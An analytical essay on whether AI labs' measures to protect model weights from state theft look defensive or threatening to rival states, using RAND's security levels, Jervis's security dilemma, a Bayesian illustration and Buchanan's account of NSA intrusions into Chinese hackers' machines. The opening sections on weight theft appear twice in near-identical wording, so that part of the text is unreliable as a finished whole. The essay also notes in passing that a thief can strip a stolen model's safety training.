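# Telling Protective AI Lab Security Measures Apart from Intelligence-Gathering Operations

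## Why protecting AI model weights can alarm a rival state

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as AI labs or frontier AI developers, have to guard those models against theft, and foreign intelligence services are the thieves they find hardest to stop. Most protective measures stay inside the company, such as locked rooms, isolated computers and checks on staff. Others extend outside it, as far as breaking into the systems an attacker works from, which involves the same techniques that spies use. A foreign government that notices a new measure has to judge whether it is defense, intelligence-gathering or preparation for an attack. A wrong judgement could be dangerous, since a state that mistakes defense for a threat tends to respond with threats of its own.

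### What a thief would get

The AI model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little over an enormous body of data until the model's outputs are good. The finished weights hold most of what the developer has paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

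Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. To run the model, the thief needs computing power, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

A stolen copy also lacks the developer's controls. A lab that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training, and that the developer then has no say over who uses the model or for what.

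Labs have secrets besides model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques that make AI systems cheaper or better. These techniques are held in code, documents and researchers' heads, and can leak in a conversation. Weights are easier to contain because a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) argued that China had limited motives for stealing AI until recently and now has better ones. The leading models have become good at finding flaws in software, and the labs hold backlogs of thousands of such flaws, which would be valuable to an intruder even without the model weights. Anthropic had also kept its Mythos model from general release, so a government that wanted to know what Mythos could do would, in Lohn's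 view, have to steal it. A state may therefore want a rival's weights to learn what the rival can do, much as it wants photographs of the rival's missiles, and not only to profit from the technology.

Lohn also called China's incentives mixed. Chinese developers compete more on cheap and widely available models than on the most capable ones, and Beijing blocks American AI services and distrusts foreign models that might contain hidden triggers. His evidence of what China has acquired concerns researchers, smuggled chips and distillation (training one's own model on the answers of someone else's), and he names no case of stolen weights. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies likewise accused Chinese companies of distilling American models in bulk, and that the Chinese embassy rejected the charge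 as an attack on China's progress. On the same day, Google's threat analysts listed model weights among the high-value targets for espionage.

The case for expecting states to go after weights rests more on motive and ability than on a public record of thefts. I don't find the thin record very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

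## Why protecting AI model weights can alarm a rival state

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have to guard those models against theft, and foreign intelligence services are the hardest thieves for them to stop. Most protective measures, such as locked rooms, isolated computers and staff checks, stay inside the company. Others extend outside it, and can go as far as breaking into an attacker's systems with the same techniques that spies use. A foreign government that notices a new measure has to judge whether it is meant for defense, intelligence-gathering or preparation for an attack. If the government mistakes defense for a threat, it may respond with threats of its own.

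### What a thief would get

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little, using an enormous body of data, until the model's outputs are good. The trained weights hold most of what the developer has paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

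Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model. Running it takes computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

A stolen copy of the weights also comes without the developer's controls. A lab that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training too, and that the developer then has no say over who uses the model or for what.

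Labs have secrets besides model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques that make AI systems cheaper or better. Researchers know these techniques and record them in code and documents, so they can leak in a conversation. Weights are easier to contain because a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) argued that China had limited motives for stealing AI until recently but now has better ones. The leading models have become good at finding flaws in software, and the labs hold backlogs of thousands of such flaws, which would be valuable even to an intruder who never reached the weights. Anthropic had also kept its Mythos model from general release, so a government that wanted to know what Mythos could do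 would, in Lohn's view, have to steal it. A state may therefore want a rival's weights to learn what the rival can do, rather than for gain, much as it wants photographs of the rival's missiles.

Lohn also called China's incentives mixed. Chinese developers compete more on cheap and widely available models than on the most capable ones, and Beijing blocks American AI services and may fear hidden triggers in foreign models. His evidence of what China has acquired concerns researchers, smuggled chips and distillation (training one's own model on the answers of someone else's), and he names no case of stolen weights. Official American accusations also focus on distillation. In September 2026, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models in bulk, a charge the Chinese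 embassy rejected as an attack on China's progress. On the same day, Google's threat analysts listed model weights among the high-value targets for espionage.

The case for expecting states to go after weights therefore rests more on their motive and ability than on publicly known thefts. But the few public cases may understate the threat. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

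### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of how well a lab protects its weights use the scale from the 2024 RAND report. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get at the weights. These range from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, extortion, job candidates planted by an outside party, armed break-ins and even military takeover. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each. A system at SL3, for example, should stop attackers up to OC3.

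| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat program, narrow software interfaces to the weights, decoy systems |
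| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on output, integrity tests for staff, a team able to find unknown software flaws |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

States are much more capable attackers than criminals. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for the first three attacker classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. An OC5 operation might involve roughly a thousand specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND wrote in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn that level into requirements.

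RAND acknowledged that these levels are informed guesses. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

An observer in Beijing or Moscow could find grounds for suspicion in RAND's list of security measures, even though the list is made up of defenses. RAND was concerned with whether the measures work, not with how they look to other states. Its overview of the five levels includes no measure that enters anyone else's computers, partly because RAND considered only what labs can do for themselves and left government action aside. At SL4, however, the security team can discover zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and at SL5 it actively looks for them. The team wants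 to close these holes in its own systems, but until the maker fixes them, they also leave every other computer that runs the software open to attack, including computers abroad. The help from national security agencies could also raise suspicion, since some of those agencies spy.

### Where the labs stand

No lab publishes its security level, so the available judgements are estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working toward SL5, guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

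More recent sources do not suggest that security has improved much since then. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers might already follow the practices of the lower levels. In August 2026, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, a set of 262 controls against organized crime and insiders that a lab could put in place within six to 12 months. The report does not rate any company's security, but such a plan would be less necessary if SL3 were already routine.

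AI developers' promises to secure their model weights are easier to find than proof that they have done so. Eleven of the published developer policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover weight security. The newsletter AI Lab Watch, a critic of the labs, judged that Anthropic and its competitors did not seem on track to protect their weights against states by 2027.

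According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, staff told OpenAI's leaders for years that its controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work, one person familiar with the matter said. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working. The charge is unproven and concerns conversations rather than weights, but it is a reminder that labs also worry about foreign countries other than China.

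If the labs now try to catch up, they will have to add many security measures quickly. A foreign intelligence service watching them will see many changes at once and will have to interpret them.

### The security dilemma

John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. States have no higher authority to protect them and can't directly observe one another's intentions. When one state arms out of fear, its neighbor sees the weapons but has to guess the motive, so it arms too. The first state takes this as proof that its fear was justified and arms further. This spiral can end in conflict even if neither side wants one.

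Robert Jervis, who worked out the theory of the security dilemma in a 1978 article, drew on the years before the First World War. Europe's military planners believed that the side that attacked first would have the advantage. A country that called up its reserves because it feared invasion therefore looked to its neighbor like a country about to invade, which gave the neighbor reason to move sooner. Trench warfare soon showed that the planners' belief was wrong, but they had acted on it. Jervis argued that how severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack has the advantage over defense and whether observers can tell the two apart. Combining these two conditions gives four possible situations.

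Some conflicts involve no such misunderstanding. Nazi Germany wanted conquest, so reassuring it was useless. A state seeking gain calls for deterrence. With AI, the motives may be mixed, since the reasons Lohn gives for Chinese theft include both industrial profit and the wish to know what an unreleased model can do.

Herz and Jervis wrote about states and their armies, so applying their idea to a company's computer security is an inference, and not an obvious one. Better security at a data center does not threaten a foreign capital the way an army corps on the border does, but it does stop a rival from seeing what is inside, and that could come to matter a great deal. Thiergart expects that once AI models do much of the work of AI research, progress could accelerate so fast that a country set back by weeks or months might never catch up, and that each side's incentive to sabotage the other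 would rise steeply. A government that believed this, and could no longer see what a foreign lab was building, might interpret the lab's secrecy as a sign of hostile preparations.

There is no direct evidence that protective measures have set off such a spiral in AI. The closest example comes from the two leading countries. The Business Standard column *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* described how Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, and how China's Ministry of Commerce reportedly met technology companies to consider export bans on China's best models. This sequence fits ordinary protectionism as well as it fits a spiral, and the columnist left the question open.

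### One lab, four responses

Suppose a lab finds signs of an intruder. An engineer's account has opened files he never uses, at hours when he was asleep, and some data has gone to a rented server abroad. The head of security suspects a particular foreign intelligence service of trying to steal the weights but cannot prove it. She has four proposals to consider.

She can move the weights to servers with no outside connection, rescreen everyone who has access to them, and withdraw access from anyone whose screening raises doubts. She can have her team search the lab's network for any intruder the automatic alarms missed. Or she can ask a government agency to break into the rented server and trace the intrusion back to the service's own machines, to find out who the thief is, what he already has and what he plans to try next.

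She could honestly describe any of the four measures as protecting the weights. But an analyst at the foreign service wasn't at her meeting and can judge only from the information that reaches him. If the servers go offline, he probably learns only that the lab has become more careful. If some of his compatriots lose their access, he could see a precaution or a company preparing for secret military work. If the search finds his colleagues' software and the lab deletes it, he would have little reason to think anyone had acted against his country. But if he finds foreign code on one of his own service's computers, he may have no way to tell from the code that the people who put it there were only looking for a thief.

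## How an observer tells a defensive measure from an offensive one

The analyst in that example has to infer a motive from a measure. Governments faced the same problem with forts, fleets and missiles long before computers, and political scientists have developed a theory about it. An observer can easily confuse how much harm a measure lets its owner do with how much it reveals about what the owner wants, and the theory helps to separate the two.

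### Jervis's two variables

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the two variables that determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first, the offense-defense balance, favors offense when a state can destroy the other side's army and take its territory more easily than it can defend its own. The second, distinguishability, which Jervis called differentiation, is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state differ from those that let it attack.

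The balance has two parts, cost and timing. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defense, arms races tend to die down, because each side can restore its security with a smaller increase than the one that alarmed it. Timing matters once both sides have their forces, because a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted if striking first gives an advantage.

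Jervis argued that a defensive advantage only softens the security dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures "comes close to abolishing it". States content with what they have can then recognize one another. They also get a warning when a neighbor plans aggression, because the neighbor must first build offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. If all states want peace, they can agree to ban those weapons.

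The two variables combine into four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offense from defense** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A milder security dilemma: peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and observers get a warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

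Jervis expected the doubly dangerous situation to produce arms races, quick wars and strong incentives to strike first. He thought Europe before 1914 came close to it, though he admitted his theory could not easily explain how the powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

Most periods of history, in his view, come closest to the milder dilemma. Fortifications make attack harder than defense, but the states that build them usually also have armies and mobile guns that could support an attack. An observer can't judge such a state by the kinds of weapons it buys. He can learn something from how much it spends, but a state may arm heavily only because it is afraid.

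If observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones but offense has the advantage, peaceful states can buy defensive arms and watch for signs of aggression. If that advantage is large enough, they may still buy offensive weapons or even attack first. In the doubly stable situation, where observers can tell the weapons apart and defense has the advantage, peaceful states don't have this incentive, so a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its aggressive intent.

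Jervis believed that Europe could have been in this last situation, the best in the table, in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood the technology they already had. Their beliefs about that technology put them in the worst cell instead. A foreign service watching an AI lab will likewise respond to what it thinks a measure can do.

To apply the table to AI labs, an observer has to treat a computer network as the territory that an attacker enters and a defender holds. It is uncertain which column the labs belong in, because experts dispute whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018, in a roundtable on *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*). The rows are easier to use, because an observer can ask whether a single measure would also help in an attack.

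### What makes a measure defensive

Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued over how to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that many cases clearly fall on one side or the other even if the line is blurred.

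Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. He conceded that no simple definition works and that almost no weapon is useful only for attack, but he thought some weapons were almost exclusively defensive. A purely defensive weapon can keep the enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Forts, fixed guns, and systems that warn of an attack fit this description. So does Russia's decision to build its railroads to a wider gauge than its neighbors used, which made supply harder for any invader, but also for a Russian army invading a neighbor.

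Weapons with limited mobility are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles are useful only when enemy planes come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover the battlefield. Jervis was more confident about weapons that depend on surprise, which he considered almost always offensive.

Even a fort can help an aggressor by protecting one border while he attacks across another. In 1936 the German Foreign Minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once German fortifications made a French invasion impossible. The forts would have freed Germany to threaten countries that relied on French help.

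Nuclear weapons made this problem worse because each superpower's safety rested on its ability to retaliate. A shield over one side's cities would have weakened the other side's protection. The United States and the Soviet Union essentially banned such shields in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as Charles Glaser, a political scientist who has developed Jervis's theory, recounts in Foreign Affairs' *Fear Factor* (2024). By contrast, Jervis classed hardening missile sites as purely defensive because it did not make a first strike easier.

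A well-guarded AI data center looks more like a hardened missile site than a missile shield, but that depends on the rival's plans. A government that planned to sabotage a foreign lab in an emergency would lose that option if the lab became secure. It might then feel less safe, even though the lab had gained no new way to harm it.

Jervis's submarine example is closer to the work of a lab's security team. Missile-carrying submarines posed little danger to each other, so a peaceful state could in principle show restraint by giving up anti-submarine weapons. But it also had a defensive reason to research those weapons, which was to learn how an enemy might find its own submarines. A lab team that looks for unknown software flaws, as RAND recommends at its higher security levels, has the same reason and causes the same suspicion, because it can't learn how others could break in without learning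 how to do so itself.

### What a state's arms reveal about its motives

An observer who classifies a weapon correctly may still learn little about its owner. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) distinguished between two reasons a state might expand, fear for its own security and greed. He preferred the word "greedy" to "expansionist" because a frightened state may expand too, and he noted that a greedy state can also be afraid.

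The distinction matters because deterrence is the standard answer to a greedy state, but the solution is less simple when the other state is insecure, as Glaser (2024) warns in *Fear Factor*.

Governments try to infer motives from arms by looking for actions that a peaceful state would have no reason to take. Jervis observed that a new railroad near a border alarms the neighbors more if it has no commercial value. When Mussolini claimed in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defense, Neville Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it could want more weapons for.

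Chamberlain's suspicion was sound, but Jervis warned that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they threaten others. A government that can't see why anyone would fear it will consider its neighbor's defenses excessive.

Peaceful states also have good reasons to buy offensive weapons. Defense may be too expensive if offense has a large advantage. A state may have to retake land lost at the start of a war, or may have promised to help an ally by attacking. Glaser added that the threat of a counteroffensive can help deter an attack. Buying an offensive weapon is therefore at most some evidence of greed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how badly a peaceful state in the same position would need the weapon.

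Jervis noted that states often can't infer each other's motives from their military forces and tend to assume the worst. Glaser objected that an observer who has learned nothing new about the other side's motives shouldn't change his estimate of them. Assuming the worst can also lead him to adopt policies that are too provocative.

In 1997, the political scientist Andrew Kydd used a game-theoretic model to show that rational states can still get into a spiral. If an observer thinks his neighbor may already feel safe, fear becomes a less likely explanation for the neighbor's new weapons, and greed a more likely one. Glaser described how this could happen to a democracy that assumes everyone knows it is peaceful. When a rival responds to it by arming, the democracy concludes that the rival must be greedy. An American lab and its government could make the same mistake if they assumed their good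 intentions were obvious in Beijing.

Motives can be even harder to read when defense has the advantage. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that all states then have reason to adopt defensive arms, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to distinguish itself from an aggressive one. In his account, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offense and defense are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. He illustrated this with the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

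States in the bottom right cell of Jervis's table may be very safe from one another and still know little about one another's intentions. For AI labs, this means that the most effective protective measures may also reveal the least about a lab's intentions, because a lab would want them whatever its motives.

### How far the critics damage the theory

The survey *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* describes how scholars have applied the theory to questions as different as what causes wars and how much states care about relative gains. Jack Levy published some of the early criticism in 1984. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), a paper on AI and international stability by an OpenAI employee, sums up the main criticisms: the theory's claims are vague, its variables are hard to measure, and its predictive power is questionable.

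Other critics revive de Madariaga's point that attackers and defenders can use most of the same weapons. Glaser replied that one should instead compare how hard attack would be if both sides had the weapon with how hard it would be if neither did. By this test, tanks helped the attacker on balance. France could have used them to stop the German invasion of 1940, but Jervis pointed out that France would not have needed tanks if Germany had none, whereas Germany could not have broken through the French lines without them.

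James Fearon argued that the frequency of war over long periods contradicts the standard predictions of offense-defense theory, a challenge that Glaser acknowledged in his notes. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also disputes the idea that states become steadily worse off as attack gets easier. In its formal model, states do best when defense has a great advantage, and their welfare falls to a low point somewhere in the middle before rising again.

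Rosato (2026) makes the most sweeping recent objection in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete as a result, and that they cannot escape it in any cell of Jervis's table.

Sean Lynn-Jones defended offense-defense theory against its critics in 1995. In 1998, Van Evera judged that the theory explains a wide range of causes of war, and he considered false beliefs that offense is dominant a more urgent danger than actual offense dominance. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still ties the feasibility of attack to the dominant military technology and its geographical setting.

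Critics of the theory attack many claims that an observer of an AI lab doesn't need. The observer only has to compare particular measures, not explain centuries of war or measure a global balance between offense and defense. Rosato may be right that the United States and China would go on competing even if every measure were transparent, but an air gap would still differ from a break-in. The complaint about measurement is a bigger problem here, because nobody has a scale for how offensive a security measure is.

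### Civilian or military, defensive or offensive

An observer of an AI lab may first want to know whether he is looking at a business or part of a military program. Hickey, following the political scientist Tristan Volpe, argues that this question comes before the question of whether a measure is offensive or defensive. Computing power, for example, is an input to AI models of every kind, so it makes little sense to call a stock of chips offensive or defensive before knowing what its owner uses it for.

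Hickey takes two concepts from work by Jane Vaynman and Volpe. Distinguishability here means how easily a technology's civilian uses can be told apart from its military ones, and integration means how widely and deeply both sectors have adopted it. Inspectors who check the use of a highly integrated technology, such as drones, are more likely to see military weaknesses along the way. Highly integrated technologies whose uses are hard to distinguish are therefore the most difficult to monitor.

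An AI model trained for medical diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage, and one that handles customer support could be repurposed for intelligence analysis. The purpose of specialized hardware is easier for an observer to judge. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan in 2009 to put the Aegis missile defense system in the Black Sea because Aegis would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. The system's narrow abilities made it easier to believe the American explanation that it was meant to defend against Iran.

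Hickey discusses what models do rather than how labs guard them, so applying the argument to security measures is an inference. But whether a lab is civilian or military and whether its actions are defensive or offensive clearly can be separate questions. A fence around a data center is defensive whether the computers inside have civilian or military uses. The fence doesn't help a foreign analyst find out which, and if soldiers guard it, he may suspect military use. A private company that breaks into a foreign ministry's computers is a civilian actor doing something offensive.

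### Signal value and capability effect

An observer who notices a new measure needs to know what its owner can now do to him. This is the measure's capability effect, and it doesn't depend on the owner's intentions. The observer also wants to know how much the measure should change his view of those intentions, which is its signal value.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes signal value precise. In terms of odds, the rule is:

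odds of greed after seeing the measure = odds before × (chance that a greedy actor adopts it ÷ chance that a security-seeking actor adopts it)

If both kinds of actor are equally likely to adopt the measure, the fraction is 1 and the observer should not change his mind. A fraction above 1 should make him more suspicious, and one below 1 less so.

Suppose the foreign analyst initially thinks there is a 25% chance that the government behind the lab is expansionist out of greed and a 75% chance that it wants only security, which gives odds of 1 to 3 that it is greedy. The probabilities below are invented to show how the rule works.

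| What the analyst sees | Chance if greedy | Chance if security-seeking | Fraction | Belief in greed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab installs an air gap, cutting its servers off from outside networks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 25% |
| Someone working for the lab's government breaks into his service's computers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 33% |
| The government gives up such break-ins, and he can verify it | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 10% |

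The break-in multiplies the original odds of 1 to 3 by 1.5, which raises them to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. The renunciation lowers the original odds to 1 to 9, or 10%.

The air gap gives its owner no means of attacking the analyst's service, but the analyst remains as suspicious as before. A lab that expects harmless security measures to reassure its rivals will probably be disappointed.

The break-in raises his suspicion only a little in this example, because a frightened government might well do the same. It has a much larger effect on capability, because foreign code is now running on his service's machines and he must deal with it whether or not he thinks its owners are greedy. The renunciation is the most informative of the three because a greedy government would seldom agree to it, although making such a promise verifiable is hard in practice.

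Much depends on how likely the analyst thinks a security-seeking government would be to break in. If he knows that his colleagues have just robbed the lab, he might put that chance at 0.85 rather than 0.6, and the break-in would raise his belief that the government is greedy only to 26%. But if he doesn't realize how threatening his own service looks, a mistake Jervis warned that states make, he might put the chance at 0.2, and the same break-in would raise his belief to 60%.

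Small errors can also add up when a lab changes many things at once. Suppose it adopts ten ordinary security measures, and the analyst wrongly thinks each is slightly more typical of a greedy actor, with a fraction of 1.1 instead of 1. If he treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence, his belief in greed rises from 25% to 46%. Treating them as independent would be a second mistake, since all ten may come from a single security plan and so provide little more evidence than one.

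### Four questions to ask about a lab's security measure

The four questions below are an original adaptation of these ideas to the security of AI labs. Nobody has tested them on real observers.

One clue is where the measure acts. Jervis's forts were defensive because they stayed in place. A lock on a lab's server room also acts only at the lab, while software planted on a foreign ministry's computers acts inside the ministry. Some measures act on the networks of a lab's suppliers, cloud providers or customers, which may be in other countries. As with the anti-aircraft missiles that covered Egypt's attack, location alone won't settle what these measures are for.

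An observer can ask what a measure collects or enables beyond stopping theft. Chamberlain asked a similar question about Germany's weapons. A record of who has opened the file of weights clearly helps protect it. A copy of a foreign agency's internal messages might also help catch a thief, but it would contain much that has nothing to do with theft. It is hard to know how much protection a lab needs. RAND's experts disagreed about what would stop the most capable states, so an outsider can easily mistake a cautious measure for an excessive one.

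Even a peaceful measure can't change a rival's beliefs if the rival never sees it, and it may mislead a rival who sees only part of it. A tour of the server room might convince a foreign inspector that it contains only defenses, but it would also show the inspector how to get past them. Jervis's suspicion of weapons that depend on surprise doesn't apply well to computer security, because some sound defenses also depend on concealment. The decoy systems that RAND recommends at SL3 would be useless if intruders knew which systems were decoys.

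An observer can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one partly by how quickly its owner could turn it to espionage or attack. Hickey argues that the longer it takes to convert a civilian technology to military use, the easier the two uses are to tell apart. The same reasoning applies to defense and attack. No one can turn a locked door into a weapon against a foreign network, but hidden access to a thief's network that lets a defender watch the thief may also let the defender copy or delete the thief's files. Conversion time matters even to an observer who trusts the other government because, as Jervis noted, leaders cannot bind their successors. If conversion would take years, the observer has time to wait for signs that it has begun.

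A favorable answer to one question doesn't cancel an unfavorable answer to another. A team that searches for unknown software flaws may work entirely inside the lab and want only to protect it, but it could hand over the flaws in an afternoon if the lab's government asked for them.

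## Buchanan's argument that cyber defense leads states into each other's networks

Jervis's forts stayed on their owner's side of the border, but in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard, argued that states defending their own networks have reasons to break into those of other states. They do this to find out who is attacking them and how, and the owners of those networks then feel threatened.

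The argument has three premises. A state that wants the option of attacking a network has to break into it long in advance. Breaking into other states' networks also helps a state that wants the best possible defense. And every intrusion into an important network threatens its owner, whatever the intruder intends. If all three are true, a state that discovers an intruder can't safely assume the intrusion is harmless, and the security dilemma extends to computer networks.

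Buchanan took much of his evidence from security companies' reports on break-ins and from documents Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA both spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks.

### Attackers have to break in early

A country can build a missile at home and aim it when war comes. Cyber weapons usually take more preparation inside the target, as Buchanan explained in a summary of his book. The attackers first have to gain access to the system they want to damage, then study it and write code to fit it. Sometimes they test the code on a replica. They can't easily use that code against a different target. A government that wants to be able to disable an enemy's network in a war therefore has to start breaking in during peacetime.

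Buchanan said in a Defense One interview, *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, that months if not years of reconnaissance in Iranian networks preceded Stuxnet, the code with which the United States and Israel reportedly attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States also prepared a larger plan, Nitro Zeus, in case nuclear negotiations failed. Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, recounts that American hackers entered Iran's financial, transportation and air defense systems and targeted its Fordo nuclear site while Washington was still seeking a diplomatic settlement. The United States never carried out the plan, but if the Iranians had found the intruders, they would have had trouble telling a contingency plan from an attack about to begin.

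The reviewers in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues mostly accepted this premise. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, noted that it contradicts the popular picture of cyberwar as cheap and fast. Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of cybersecurity, agreed that intrusions are slow but thought Buchanan made it sound too easy to wait inside a network until the time comes to act. Intruders can find it hard to keep access to a system that isn't connected to the internet, and the longer they wait, the more likely they are to be caught. The target may also change its software and make the intruders' code useless, perhaps without knowing it.

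If Slayton is right, an intruder who has prepared an attack has some reason to use it before losing the chance, so the victim has more to fear than Buchanan's account suggests.

The same reasoning applies to AI labs, although Buchanan did not discuss them. A government that wanted to be able to sabotage a rival's lab in a crisis would have to get into the lab's systems well beforehand. Defenders who find an intruder can't assume that he came only to copy the model weights.

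### Defenders gain from breaking in too

Buchanan's most original premise concerns defense. He wrote that "fully maximizing network security necessitates intrusion into the networks of other actors".

Many hacking techniques work only while the victim doesn't know about them. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator under Obama, said that anyone who knows much about such a capability can defend against it very easily. A defender can therefore benefit from breaking into the attacker's systems. If he learns which machines the attacker operates from, he can block traffic to and from them. If he gets a copy of the attacker's code, he can search his own network for traces of it to check whether the attacker is already there. A list of intended targets shows him where to strengthen his defenses. And if he finds a zero-day that the attacker is about to use, he can warn the software's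 maker in time.

An army could also improve its defenses by stationing troops inside a neighboring country to watch for attack preparations, but that would be an invasion. A network intrusion is a form of spying, which states have long tolerated to some degree, so governments can get the same kind of warning with much less political damage.

### BYZANTINE CANDOR

The best evidence for this premise is an NSA operation against Chinese hackers. In the mid-2000s the agency began using the code name BYZANTINE HADES for a series of intrusions it attributed to China. A State Department cable quoted by The Washington Times (2011) dated the intrusions to at least 2003 and listed US and foreign governments and American defense contractors among the victims. NSA slides that Der Spiegel published in 2015 listed more than 500 significant intrusions into Defense Department systems, at least 1,600 penetrated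 computers, and over $100 million spent assessing the damage and rebuilding networks.

The NSA divided these intrusions into 12 groups, according to the Washington Free Beacon. One group, BYZANTINE CANDOR, targeted the Defense Department and information about oil deals and current world events. Its hackers sent emails that led people to a Facebook page, which the hackers used to take control of the visitors' computers.

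Buchanan recounts that defenders in the NSA's Threat Operations Center asked Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, for "actionable intelligence" on this group of hackers. The center was set up in 2004 to detect attacks on military networks, as Quirk (2004) told NSA staff in *Mixing SIGINT and Information Assurance*.

The unit first got into midpoints, the intermediate machines the hackers worked through, and watched the hackers from there. In the earlier example of the burgled lab, the rented server would be a midpoint. The unit then penetrated five computers from which the Chinese launched their operations.

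The Americans found information on these machines about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, other government employees and employees of defense contractors. They also obtained the hackers' source code and new tools, and details of the software flaws the hackers were exploiting. Buchanan adds that the Americans learned about past victims and the hackers themselves.

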